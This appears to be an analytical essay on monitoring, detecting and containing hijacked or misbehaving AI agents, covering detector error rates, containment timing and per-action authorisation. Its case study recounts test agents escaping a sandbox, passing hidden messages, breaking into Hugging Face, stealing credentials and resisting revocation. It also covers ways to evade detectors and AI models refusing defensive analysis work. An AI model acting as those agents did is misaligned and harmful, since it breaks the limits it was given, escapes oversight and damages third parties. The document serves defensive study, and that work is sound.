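Security teams already combine records from different systems, for example by comparing payment and login logs to detect a stolen password. This is more valuable with agents, because many harmful sequences of actions look ordinary in any one log. In the returns example, the database shows that the agent looked up 50 customers, and the courier's website shows a booking with long notes. A reviewer would have to see both records to suspect a leak.

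Joining can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the company in the second row adds a check in another system, also with a 90% catch rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate, and alerts analysts only when both checks flag an action. If the checks' errors are independent, both will flag one in a million harmless actions. The company would get about 1 false alarm and 8 true ones a day, but would miss one more harmful action a day than with a single check.

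The checks are unlikely to be that independent. A legitimate month-end task may make an agent read more from the database and send more email on the same day, so both checks flag the same harmless work. If 10% of the harmless actions that trigger the first check also trigger the second, the company gets 100 false alarms, compared with 1,000 from the first check alone and 1 if the checks were independent.

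Grouping actions by session doesn't improve the odds by itself. If the million actions belong to 20,000 sessions of 50 actions each, and the company flags every session that contains a flagged action, it will wrongly flag about 5% of harmless sessions, which is again nearly 1,000 a day. The odds improve when the company uses one event to reinterpret another. For example, a changed account number looks suspicious when the phone log shows no call to the supplier.

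To link an agent's actions across systems, a detection tool needs those systems to share identifiers. The mailbox may identify the agent by an application number, while the payment system identifies it by a service account. Unless something connects the two, the tool can't detect that the same agent used both systems. Attaching the same label to a task in every system it passes through would solve this.

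The systems' clocks also have to agree. A clerk takes minutes to move from the contract store to the payment system, so a two-second error hardly matters. An agent might read a customer's record and send an email half a second later. If the email system's clock is two seconds slow, the log will show the email first, and a rule that looks for an email sent after a record is read will miss it.

Agents must not be able to change the logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend isolating agents from the logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it. They also recommend keeping unified audit logs of everything agents send each other, and using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with the system logs. An agent's report of what it did can be wrong, so the record kept by the system it acted on, such as a payment system,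 is better evidence.

Valente and Zalewski describe a broad approach to detection at Google, which combines server logs and signals from employees' devices with records of agents' prompts, plans and tool calls. The aim is to compare an agent's actions with what its user wanted and what company policy allows.

### How well detection works in tests

Researchers have begun to measure how well software can spot a hijacked agent from its trace, the record of its tool calls and their results. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, far more than a company would expect among its own sessions. None of the evaluations varied that share, so they didn't measure how well detectors work when attacks are rare.

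Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on two datasets. The first, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic traces from email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. The second consists of recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and includes 2,294 runs in which the attack succeeded and 392 without an attack. The detectors scored each session after it had finished, so in these tests they could identify attacks but not prevent them.

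One detector scored sessions by the tools the agent had called and by features such as the length of the trace. It ranked a random attacked session from AgentDrift as more suspicious than a random harmless one 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were attacked, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and only about 15 of those alerts would be correct.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves a goal the user didn't set. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) takes a similar approach on a third dataset, OpenAgentSafety. A language model labels actions as benign, suspicious or malicious, and one malicious label or three suspicious ones flag the trace. A cheaper version uses rules to choose which actions the model reads. After tuning, it used less than a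 third as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

The table shows how these detectors would do if 2% of sessions were bad. The final figures in the last two rows are calculated from the published error rates.

| Detector | Dataset | Bad sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alerts that would be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and trace features | AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 8% |
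| Order of tool calls | AgentDrift | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| Full audit by a language model | OpenAgentSafety | 82% | 12% | 12% |
| Selective audit, tuned | OpenAgentSafety | 73% | 5.9% | 20% |

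These false alarm rates are per session, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.1% assumed earlier, which was per action. At 0.1% per action, a session of 40 actions would have about a 4% chance of a false alarm, close to the best rate in the table. Many real sessions are shorter than 40 actions, though, so 0.1% per action may still be optimistic.

The same monitor, running the same model, wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31% on AgentDrift, partly because AgentDrift includes harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. A company can't tell from either figure how often the monitor would wrongly flag its own agents.

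Some detectors that read the full text of a trace did almost perfectly because they relied on wording peculiar to their dataset. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training traces and only 5% of attacked ones, an accident of how the dataset's creators had generated it. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in nearly every successful attack and in no harmless run. When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, none did better than guessing.

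New tools also led to more false alarms. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools, the false alarm rate of the detector in the table's first row rose from 19% to 66%. Companies often connect agents to new tools, so a working detector could become nearly useless within months unless someone retrains it. Training with some tool names hidden reduced this problem considerably for the detector that reads the order of calls.

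An attacker might also evade detection easily. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the first detector's catch rate from 77% to 3%, because the detector had learned to associate short tool results with attacks. The researchers didn't check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent. Only one of the eleven earlier evaluations had tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

Prompt injection filters can also produce alarms for analysts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that their false alarm rates on harmless tool results ranged from 0% to over 90%. One filter, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, enough to stop 69% of the tasks. A vendor's figures for web pages or emails are therefore a poor guide to how well its filter will work with an agent.

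The public evidence for commercial tools that learn how a company's own agents normally behave is mostly vendors' claims. Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy* quotes Rittenhouse of AWS as saying that an agent "really does look like a potential insider threat", and that detection must therefore focus on behaviour. This is a reasonable argument for buying such a tool, but it does not show how well one works. AWS states that its GuardDuty product already provides the monitoring that agents need, but gives no catch rate or false alarm rate.

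A company could estimate a detection product's false alarm rate itself by running the product on its agents' logs for a month and investigating a sample of the alerts. The catch rate is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many real attacks the product missed. The company would have to stage its own attacks, and the accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely they resembled real ones.

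## Detection and response time

The damage from hijacked agents depends on the time to containment, which runs from the first harmful action until no further harmful action is possible. Even a detector that flags every hijacked agent prevents no damage if the agents finish before anyone acts on the alerts.

Suppose the supplier agent misreads a letter about a bank merger and starts changing the account numbers of suppliers that use a different bank. After one minute the number of changes crosses a threshold and the monitoring software raises an alert, which is the first signal. Triage takes the next five minutes, most of which the alert spends in a queue before an analyst opens it and sees that the changes are wrong. The decision takes another three minutes, because she doesn't know whether she may switch off an agent that the finance department relies on. She then revokes the agent's token,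 and a minute later the payment system stops accepting it. This is the effective stop, ten minutes after the first wrong change.

In this example, a perfect detector would save one minute out of ten. Authorising analysts in advance to stop the agent without asking anyone would save nearly three minutes and cost almost nothing. A company that wants to respond faster should first find its slowest stage, which may well not be detection.

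An agent's actions can also keep taking effect long after an analyst decides to stop it. If the payment system accepts a revoked token for another hour, or the agent has already queued 300 changes, the harm continues after the analyst has closed her ticket.

### Measures that sound alike

Security companies publish several other intervals, and it is easy to confuse them with time to containment.

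| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Time to containment | the first harmful action happens | no further harmful action is possible |
| Dwell time | an intruder gets in | someone discovers the intruder |
| Mean time to detect | an incident begins | the security team notices it |
| Mean time to respond | the team notices the incident | the team first acts, contains the incident or fully recovers, depending on who is counting |
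| Breakout time | an intruder enters a first system | the intruder moves to another system |

Dwell time is measured only until an intruder is discovered, so a company can have a short dwell time and still take days to remove them. Mean time to respond is the least reliable of these measures for comparing companies, because its end point varies so much. A company that counts opening a ticket as the response can halve its mean time by opening tickets sooner, even if it removes intruders no faster.

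Breakout time, which the security company CrowdStrike popularised, measures how quickly an attacker spreads beyond the first system they break into. Defenders can use it to estimate roughly how long they have to respond. It makes little sense for an organisation's own agent, which doesn't break in and may have access to several systems from its first day. Dwell time has the same problem because it is also counted from a break-in. Time to containment works for both intruders and the organisation's own agents because it can be counted from the first harmful action.

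Average response times can also mislead. Suppose a company contains nine incidents in five minutes each, but a tenth starts on a Friday evening and lasts 60 hours. The median is five minutes and the mean is about six hours. If harm is proportional to duration, the tenth incident causes almost 99% of the total, so the company learns more from its slowest response than from either average.

### How much harm fits into the delay

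The simplest model of the damage is

*H* = *r* × *T*

where *H* is the number of harmful actions, *r* is the number per minute and *T* is the time to containment in minutes. An agent that takes 200 harmful actions a minute will take 2,000 if containment needs ten minutes. If the company can tolerate only 50, it has 50 / 200 = 0.25 minutes, or 15 seconds. An analyst can't open an alert, understand it and revoke a token in 15 seconds, so only automatic containment would be fast enough.

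The company could also change the other numbers. If each action damages *h* records, the total damage is *r* × *T* × *h* records. Suppose each action can change up to 40 records.

| Change | Actions per minute | Time to containment | Records per action | Records damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10 minutes | 40 | 80,000 |
| Faster response | 200 | 15 seconds | 40 | 2,000 |
| Lower rate | 5 | 10 minutes | 40 | 2,000 |
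| Less harm per action | 200 | 10 minutes | 1 | 2,000 |

Cutting the response time, the rate of actions or the number of records per action to a fortieth has the same effect. Because the reductions multiply, cutting each of the three to less than a third would be about as effective and may be much easier. The company would need to respond in about three minutes and limit activity to about 58 actions a minute, with no more than about 12 records per action.

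A lower rate limit also slows legitimate work. An agent limited to five actions a minute needs nearly seven hours for a job of 2,000 steps. It makes more sense to limit only the dangerous actions. An agent could read contracts as fast as it likes but change at most five account numbers a minute. Few finance departments would notice that limit, because suppliers rarely change banks. The limit has to cover all the company's agents together, since 40 agents making five changes each would make 200 a minute.

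A cap on the daily total may be even better than a rate limit, which only gives someone more time to respond. If the payment system accepts at most 50 account changes a day from agents, the damage can't exceed that daily limit, even if nobody looks at the alert until Monday.

The model fails when a single action does all the damage. At PocketOS, for example, stopping the agent a second after its request would not have prevented any of it.

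It also fails when some actions make later ones more harmful. An intruder might spend hours on attempts that achieve nothing, then find an administrator's token and do more damage in the next minute than in all the hours before. The harm would then depend mostly on whether the intruder was contained before or after finding the token.

### How fast intruders move

The intervals that security companies publish mostly concern human attackers. They still indicate how much time defenders have.

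One of the best-known sources is *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report from Google Cloud. According to SecurityWeek, it draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The sample therefore consists largely of organisations that needed Mandiant's help, and it probably leaves out incidents that companies handled easily themselves. Google also sells security products and services, so it benefits if readers worry about fast attackers. But records of actual investigations are better evidence than a survey of opinions.

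Some criminals divide up the work. One group gets into a company's systems, for example through a malicious advertisement, and hands the access to a second group that does the serious damage, such as deploying ransomware. According to the report, the median time between the first access and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Google Cloud explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred malware or connection during the initial infection. Most of the drop to 22 seconds may therefore reflect closer cooperation between criminals, not faster work by either group. The figure also doesn't measure how long a typical attacker takes to steal or encrypt a company's data. The change is still serious for defenders, because an analyst once had hours to get to a low-priority alert about a malicious advertisement before the more dangerous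 second group arrived. Mandiant warns that minor alerts can now become major compromises very quickly.

Some attackers move more slowly. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in the previous reporting period. Mandiant attributes this largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers. Some of these intruders hide in devices at the edge of a network, which typically don't produce the usual monitoring data. A company that prepares only for attackers who try to finish before anyone responds, such as ransomware gangs, may miss spies who benefit from staying unnoticed.

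Attackers can also gain powerful permissions within minutes. In February 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described an intrusion in which the attacker gained administrator access in about eight minutes. This is a single case from a company that sells protection against such attacks, so it doesn't show how quickly attackers usually gain such access. The analyst in the supplier example, who needed ten minutes, would have responded about two minutes after this attacker became an administrator.

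None of these intervals describes an organisation's own agents. An intruder has to find a way in and then look for something worth taking, whereas an agent already has its permissions and its first mistake may be the harmful one. At PocketOS the deletion took seconds, while the data exposure that followed an agent's bad advice at Meta lasted almost two hours. These two cases are too different to average, and a company would do better to work out how long its own agents' actions stay reversible.

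### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 belongs in both groups because OpenAI's own agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped from the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's answers.

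The agents uploaded specially prepared datasets that made Hugging Face's processing software reveal credentials and run commands, then used those credentials to reach other systems.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company says it recovered about 17,600 agent actions, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The first was at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last was about four and a half days later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the extracts in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Before that, they were getting out of OpenAI's environment and setting up a base on a machine elsewhere.

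noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions on each day. The averages in the third column follow from those numbers.

| Day (UTC) | Recovered actions | Average per minute | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 2.9 | Escape and setting up a command channel |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 | Reconnaissance |
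| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 | Using stolen credentials in the internal network |
| Monday 13 July, to 14:14 | 1,130 | 1.3 | Taking data and cleaning up |

The 17,613 actions averaged 2.7 a minute over the full 6,466 minutes. The agent in the earlier model took 200 actions a minute, more than 70 times as many. One person could type three commands a minute but would need to sleep during the four and a half days, and a small team working in shifts could keep up that pace throughout.

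The true rate may have been higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. The average also doesn't show short bursts of activity. Hatagale writes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that one stolen credential gave administrator access to two clusters (groups of machines that a company manages together) within one second, which left no time to respond between the two.

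Most of the 17,613 actions did no harm. The extracts from the timeline describe many paths that failed, and Hatagale counts only 56 actions that moved data out, about 0.3% of the total. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, says that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud provider with a setting that only simulates the action (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The agent's choice spared Hugging Face some damage, but a criminal's agent might not make the same choice.

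The harm was therefore very uneven, as in the example of the intruder who finds an administrator's token. OpenAI says that the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. noze attributes much of the final step to a provisioning error that gave a shared account administrator rights everywhere. If that account had had narrower rights, many of the later actions would have failed, however quickly the agents acted.

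### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a language model that sorts security signals from everyday noise, and reports that correlating those signals flagged the compromise.

Accounts differ on what went wrong next. noze writes that nothing correlated the separate warnings during the attack. Miggo's *An autonomous agent ran 17,600 actions against Hugging Face* reports that the software did combine the signals, but didn't rank the resulting alert high enough to page the on-call team. Miggo has a reason to emphasise failures of this kind, because it sells software that blocks attacks without waiting for an analyst. But Hatagale and Hugging Face's first disclosure both agree with Miggo's version, so it is more likely to be right.

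In terms of the four stages, the first signal arrived but triage failed. None of these accounts includes how long the alert waited, so we can't tell how many of the 13 hours a prompt page would have saved.

The timing made a missed page more serious. The agents broke in on a Saturday, and about two-thirds of the recovered actions happened that day and on Sunday. Fewer people work at the weekend, so an alert that doesn't page anyone can easily wait until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week". This should help, but an alert would still page nobody if the software rated its severity too low.

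Deleting what the agents had installed was also not enough to stop them. They had set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines, and they could switch between several public websites to send commands. Hatagale points out that closing one channel moved the traffic to another. The agents had also stolen a key for signing identity tokens, so they could make new tokens if Hugging Face revoked the old ones. According to noze, the last recorded action came after the security team had cut off network access.

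The team then had to work out which credentials to replace. It used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which Hugging Face says took hours instead of the usual days. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded the rest. Any secret the team missed might have let an intruder back in, so faster analysis can reduce the time needed to stop an attack reliably, as well as the time spent on paperwork afterwards.

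This work was also delayed at the start. Forlini reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the analysis because it involved real attack code, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. The company now advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. AI helped Hugging Face detect and investigate the attack, but a person still had to receive the alert between those two steps.

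### OpenAI's response to its own agents

OpenAI had more warning than Hugging Face and took longer to act. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to test agents that were using Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, to leave each other messages and move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop.

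Here the signal arrived and triage found the right source, but the decision was wrong. This mistake is easy to make with one's own agents. Scanning a network for weak points would look alarming from a stranger, but these agents were taking a hacking test, so the scanning may have seemed like part of it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

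The next attempt to contain the agents was quick but didn't last. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, responders found evidence that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials the same day. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages in Artifactory and gained access to the public internet. The response took less than a day if it is counted as finished on 5 July, but by the stricter definition of containment it wasn't finished, because the agents could still do harm.

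Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity on its own systems. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised it was the source of the intrusion when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

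By then the agents also had administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Sabin reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Agents running on a different model had found signing material that earlier agents left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 message stores. OpenAI calls these steps initial containment. It reported that it had shut down all work with the model family behind the attack by 23 July, but found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Counting from the alert on 19 July, the response took one, four or ten days, depending on which of these events marks the end. Initial containment took 23 days if the count starts from the alert on 27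 June. Hugging Face had cut the agents off from its systems a week before OpenAI began to contain them.

### Speed, persistence or slow escalation

Most commentators emphasise the agents' speed. In a post on the timeline, Willison (2026) takes it to mean that the agents differed from a human attacker mainly in speed, and that a human could have found the same flaws. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, while the methods were familiar.

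The agents averaged 2.7 actions a minute, which makes speed a less convincing explanation for their success. At half that pace, they would have needed up to 26 hours to take over the clusters instead of 13. They would still have finished during the weekend, and a low-ranked alert would still not have paged anyone.

Persistence seems more important. The agents made more than 1,000 attempts on the Friday, achieved little, and carried on. Miggo observes that a human attacker chooses carefully what to try because time is limited, while an agent tries the next idea. A person taking 500 actions a day would need about seven working weeks to take 17,613. A skilled person would skip many of the hopeless ones, so the real gap is smaller, but few people would keep going through so many failures.

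OpenAI's investigation supports this. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to probe its environment and join the discussion. An agent that gave up on an impossible task after an hour would have been much less likely to end up in another company's systems. This suggests that capping how long an agent may keep trying after repeated failures could also limit harm.

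Slow escalation probably contributed most to the damage at both companies. At Saturday's average rate, the agents would have taken about 53 actions if a responder had contained them within ten minutes of their first command. Even after an hour they would have taken about 320, whereas taking over the clusters took up to 13 hours. This assumes an early alert. If the alert came only after the agents had administrator access, paging a responder promptly would have reduced the theft but not prevented the takeover. The effect of slow escalation is clearer at OpenAI, because people looked at the activity on 27 June and let it continue.

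The three causes partly overlap. In the extracts from its timeline, Hugging Face argues that the volume of attempts changed the problem, because thousands of failures hid the successful path. A slower or less persistent agent would have produced fewer confusing signals, and the alert might have received a higher severity rating. But the software had apparently already picked out the attack despite the volume, in which case a better severity rule would have been enough to wake someone up.

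Two of the weaknesses had nothing to do with speed, which favours a more ordinary explanation. The shared account had excessive rights, and OpenAI's test environment let isolated agents all reach one service connected to the network. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), a security engineer calls the incident a major operational security failure rather than an AI capability result. He is right about the design, but the agents were also able to find previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and keep up a campaign that no person directed.

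Hatagale suggests a practical test based on Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the attack with representative commands and the phases in order. A company could stage similar actions in a test system and record which action sets off its first alert. Counting actions is useful because an alert after ten minutes may come after 27 actions at this attack's average pace, or after 2,000 from a faster agent. The company should also record when the alert reaches a person, and preferably run the exercise on a Saturday night.

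## Authorising each action and containing threats automatically

An agent can finish doing damage before an analyst opens the alert. A company can therefore check each action before the agent takes it, and let software contain some threats without waiting for a person.

Many systems check a program's permissions once, when it starts, and then reuse the answer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners illustrate the danger with an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker later compromises that component, the agent still relies on the "allow" decisions stored at start-up, so it can use sensitive account-management functions that should need a new check each time. Because the agents are also poorly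 separated, the attacker can move on to those that handle billing and refunds, and then steal data and manipulate payments.

Even if the system checks every call, it needs to consider more than the agent's identity and permissions. Suppose it checks only whether the support agent may change customer accounts. That check passes at start-up and still passes after the attack, because the agent and its permissions are the same. The system also needs to check, for example, which ticket the agent is working on and whether that ticket concerns the account the agent is trying to change.

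The agencies recommend that a central service approve or deny each request, and that the agent give fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call. These measures would stop an attacker who depends on an old approval or a copied credential. They would do much less against one who gets the real agent to make the request.

### How Beyond Zero decides

Google's Beyond Zero, designed by Valente and Zalewski, is meant to supply the missing information. It decides separately whether to allow each action on each piece of data, regardless of whether the request comes from a person or an agent and which application they use.

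The base of the design, called the floor, is a set of fixed rules that apply regardless of an AI model's output. A reasoning engine above the floor uses AI to assess behaviour and adds obstacles when an action looks unusual or risky. Because the floor is fixed, a company can verify in advance that certain things will never happen, which would be very hard if a model made every decision.

Valente and Zalewski write that authorising tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second strains Google's older infrastructure. No AI model could evaluate each action while someone waits for a file to open. The system therefore does much of the reasoning beforehand and stores the results as attributes, which are short facts that a rule can look up. Some attributes describe the person or agent, such as their team and seniority. Others describe how sensitive the data is or what someone is currently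 working on. For example, an attribute might record that a support worker is currently assigned only to customers A, B and C.

These stored facts can go out of date, just like the support agent's stored "allow" decisions, so a check on every action is only as current as the facts it uses. If a manager takes the worker off customer B at noon and the attributes update overnight, the worker can still open B's records all afternoon. This is a much smaller error than trusting a compromised component indefinitely.

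A fast check compares each request with the rules and attributes and can block it before any access. A slower check examines a longer series of actions, usually afterwards, and can find patterns that no single request would reveal. Valente and Zalewski expect the slower check to take minutes instead of hours or days. An agent making 200 calls a minute would make 1,000 during a five-minute investigation, so the slower check can stop a harmful series partway but can't prevent it from starting.

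The engine issues a challenge if its assessment is uncertain. The user might have to explain why they need a file, touch a security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. If the risk seems serious, the engine imposes a longer-lasting containment, which removes some or all of the user's access. Passing a challenge lifts some containments. Before lifting others, the security team may interview the user and their manager.

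Almost all of these challenges need a person to respond, so an agent working overnight would have to stop until its user woke up. A team with many agents could again receive more requests than it can judge properly.

### SalesGenie and the strategy document

Valente and Zalewski give the example of an agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a highly sensitive strategy document in Google Drive. BeyondCorp, Google's earlier design, allows this because SalesGenie and the employee who prompted it both have valid identities and certificates, and both may read sales reports.

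Beyond Zero takes more into account. The employee works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast and has a raised risk score after recently trying to open material unrelated to that work. The document belongs to the most sensitive class of data, and normally only the Strategy and Finance teams use it. Policy requires anyone opening such data to have a work assignment that calls for it, and this employee has none.

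The system issues two challenges. The employee has to confirm that they meant SalesGenie to open the document, then get approval from the team that owns it. Meanwhile, a slower analysis goes through the employee's recent activity and might find attempts to take data out of the company. In the example, the employee doesn't clear the challenges, the analysis finishes, and the system contains the employee. Valente and Zalewski expect software to make the vast majority of these containment decisions itself and pass only a tiny percentage to people.

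The example supports the case for AI reasoning less than it first seems to. SalesGenie's first obstacle was a fixed rule about work assignments, and AI mainly prepared the facts for that rule. An ordinary sharing list limited to Strategy and Finance would also have kept SalesGenie out. Keeping such lists accurate for millions of documents is probably hard, though, so there may be a good case for having AI maintain them.

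The response in the example would also be unfair to an innocent employee. If a stranger's email had hijacked SalesGenie, the employee would truthfully answer that they never asked for the document. The right response would be to contain the agent, but in the example the unanswered challenges count against the employee.

Valente and Zalewski describe a design but report no measured outcomes, such as how many attacks it has stopped, how often it wrongly challenges people or how much delay it adds.

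### Judging an action by the session so far

Errico's specification, AARM, describes software that authorises an agent's actions using context mainly from the current session. The software records what the user asked for, what the agent has done, which data it has read and what its tools returned. Before each action, the software decides whether to allow, deny, modify or defer the action, or ask for stronger authorisation.

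The software blocks some actions in every session, but whether it allows most others depends on what happened earlier in the session. An agent may have permission to send email, but the software stops it from emailing an outside address straight after reading customers' personal data. The software would normally block an agent from deleting database records, but might allow it if the user had asked the agent to "clean up my test data". If an agent starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window and nothing in the session explains why, the software holds the action until it has more information.

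AARM and Beyond Zero would probably catch different attacks. The returns agent that leaks customer records is doing the kind of work its company gave it, so its role and assignments look normal. But its session shows that it read a stranger's email, looked up 50 customers and then wrote to a courier's website. If the employee did ask SalesGenie for the strategy document, SalesGenie's session might contain nothing odd, and the employee's job would be the better clue.

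The software can also wrongly allow an action because the user requested it. In the agencies' patching scenario, an employee asked an agent to delete firewall logs that the employee had no authority over. The deletion matched the request, so a session-based check would also have to cover the employee's own permissions. Errico defines what such software must do but leaves building it to others, so there is no catch rate or false alarm rate to judge it by.

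Fokou built and timed the system that separates the model that reasons from the program that acts. It runs the fastest check first. Fixed rules took less than a millisecond, a classifier took a median of 1.9 seconds, and another language model took 2.1 seconds. Fokou expects better engineering to cut the classifier's time to under 50 milliseconds.

An extra two seconds per call would make a job 40% longer for an agent that makes one call every five seconds. But an agent that makes 200 calls a minute, one after another, would slow to about 26 a minute. Fokou expects fixed rules to settle most legitimate actions, so the average delay should be far smaller than two seconds.

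Stricter checking also blocked more legitimate work. The strictest setting stopped the three test attacks that the default let through, but it blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions (36%). Few companies would accept that to stop three more attacks, except perhaps for an agent that can move money.

### Which threats to contain automatically

AWS argues for automated, tiered responses, in which software immediately contains some agent behaviour and people judge the rest. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a research system with three such tiers. In the first, the system gathers information without asking anyone. In the second, it carries out reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, once a second AI model has checked the evidence. In the third, an analyst must approve severe steps, such as disconnecting a machine. However, the paper also says the system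 can't change any infrastructure without a person's approval, so it is unclear whether the second tier is automatic.

A simple calculation shows why tiers make sense. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that would happen while waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of containing something harmless. If a person would order the same containment for a real attack anyway, acting at once is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

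*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

The figures in this table are invented.

| Containment | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm while waiting | Act at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | $100 | $9,900 | 1% |
| Disable an employee's account | $1,000 | $9,000 | 10% |
| Stop all payments | $90,000 | $10,000 | 90% |

A company with these costs should pause an agent automatically even if 98 out of 100 alarms are false. If 2% of sessions were bad, between 5% and 32% of alerts in the tests of hijack detectors would have been true. That accuracy is high enough to justify pausing an agent, but far too low to justify stopping all payments.

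A faster agent does more harm before anyone responds to an alarm, which raises *H* and lowers the threshold. The same doubtful alarm might therefore justify pausing a fast agent but only a phone call about a slow one.

*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) uses a related score to choose between responses. It multiplies each response's containment value by 0.7 and subtracts 0.3 times its business impact. In the paper's worked example, isolating a finance workstation scores 0.599 and disabling the user's account scores 0.498. But isolating the workstation contains more and disrupts less, so it would score higher with any positive weights, and the example doesn't test a trade-off. The score also leaves out the probability that the alarm is real. The prototype took only about half a second on a synthetic network of 50 nodes, but that speed doesn't show that it chooses good responses.

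### How much time AI saves defenders

SENTINEL-RL is one of the faster systems with published timings. It monitors login records for signs of an intruder moving between machines, recommends a response and writes an explanation for the analyst. Vallabhaneni and colleagues ran it 100 times on one 32-core computer.

| Stage | Median time (seconds) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the alert | 2.31 | 36.7% |
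| Extracting the relevant part of the network | 0.08 | 1.3% |
| Summarising it for the decision model | 0.05 | 0.8% |
| Choosing an action | 0.04 | 0.6% |
| Checking the evidence | 0.07 | 1.1% |
| Writing the explanation | 3.78 | 60.0% |
| Total | 6.33 | 100% |

In their abstract, Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe the 6.3 seconds as a full cycle that includes human approval. But the measurement ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, so it excludes the time the analyst takes to approve it, which may be the slowest step.

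The alert time also depends on the test's setup. The system raises an alert after 25 logins within ten seconds, and the test sent ten artificial logins per second. The 25th login therefore arrived about 2.4 seconds after the first, which accounts for nearly all of the delay. An intruder who made only two logins a second would never trigger the alert.

Writing the explanation takes 60% of the time, while the decision takes less than a tenth of a second. A company could therefore start reversible containment first and get the explanation a few seconds later, but an analyst who has to approve a drastic action needs the explanation beforehand.

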